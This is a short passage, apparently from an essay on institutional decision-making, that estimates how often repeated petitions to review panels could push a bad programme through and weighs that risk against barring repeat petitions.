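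Supporters can also petition repeatedly. If members backed a bad programme every time and new panels heard it every three years, it would have about a 25% chance of reaching an island within ten petitions, even if the panels were independent. Its chance of getting past both sets would still be under 1%. The assembly could reduce these risks by forbidding repeated petitions, but then a mistaken refusal would be final.
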